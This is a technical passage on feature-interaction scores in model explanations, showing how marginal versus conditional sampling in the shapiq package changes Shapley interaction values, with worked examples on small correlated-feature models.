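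The attributions alone would not distinguish AND from OR, since each sensor gets 1/4 in both models. The ranking depends on the difference between a and b, while the interaction score depends on their sum. So changing a model's outputs on impossible inputs can reverse the sign of the interaction score without changing the ranking.

The interaction score also depends on how independent sampling is done. If the generator draws each removed value separately instead of taking both from one record, v with nothing kept becomes (1 + a + b)/4. The interaction score is then 1/4 − (a + b)/4, half as large in every row.

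Conditional sampling gives all three models −1/2 because the second reading adds nothing to the first. This redundancy is in the data, so any model that returns 0 and 1 on the two real records would get the same score. A positive score does not always mean synergy. At (0, 0) the sensors are just as redundant, but the score is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1/2 = +1/2 because the output is below its average.

### An interaction in a model with one feature

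For correlated features, conditional sampling can report an interaction where the formula has none. Take the earlier model f = x₁, with a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and the unread x₂. Independent sampling gives x₁ − x₁ − 0 + 0 = 0, as one would expect. Conditional sampling gives

I = x₁ − x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0 = −0.9x₂

At (1, 1.5) the score is −1.35, larger in magnitude than the model's output of 1. The score makes sense as a measure of information, because x₂ helps predict the output only when x₁ is unknown. But it is not evidence that the model combines the two features.

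The opposite error is also possible. Let the model be x₁ · x₂, which does nothing except combine its features, with the same correlation. At (1, 1), the product is 1, and its average over the population is 0.9. Keeping one feature at 1 leaves an average output of 0 under independent sampling and 0.9 under conditional sampling. The scores are

- independent sampling: 1 − 0 − 0 + 0.9 = 1.9
- conditional sampling: 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.9 = 0.1

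If the features were uncorrelated, both would give 1. Conditional sampling almost removes the interaction here, because each feature predicts the other so well that either one nearly determines the product.

Errors in a learned generator also affect interaction scores more than attributions. For f = x₁ at (1, 1.5), the earlier generator that learned a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.9 makes each attribution wrong by 0.3 and the interaction score wrong by 0.6 (−0.75 instead of −1.35).

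### Choosing a generator in shapiq

The package *shapiq* calculates these scores for pairs and larger groups of features. For tabular data, the user can choose a marginal imputer (the package's term for a generator), for independent sampling, or a conditional one. Switching from the marginal imputer to an accurate conditional one, with everything else unchanged, would change the AND model's score from +1/2 to −1/2.

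Shapley values and interaction indices together don't add up to the prediction minus the average. For explanations, Muschalik and colleagues therefore prefer related scores that do, and *shapiq* offers several. With two features, these scores all give the same breakdown: each feature gets the change in v from adding it first, and the pair gets the interaction score. For f = x₁ at (1, 1.5), the result is

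| Imputer | x₁ | x₂ | The pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional, with the true correlation | 1 | 1.35 | −1.35 | 1 |

Listing interactions separately still gives credit to x₂, the feature the model doesn't read. Its score doubles from 0.675 to 1.35, and a negative interaction offsets it. A chart of only the single-feature scores would still rank x₂ first, and those scores would add up to 2.35 instead of 1.

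The package also includes stored results for 2,042 test problems, some of which use the conditional imputer to explain predictions. For problems with up to 16 features, Muschalik and colleagues evaluated every possible kept set and calculated the exact scores, which they call ground truth. Developers can use these scores to check whether a faster method gets the same results with fewer model runs. The scores are exact only for the value function that the chosen imputer produced, so a method could match all of them and still report an interaction in a model that uses only one feature.
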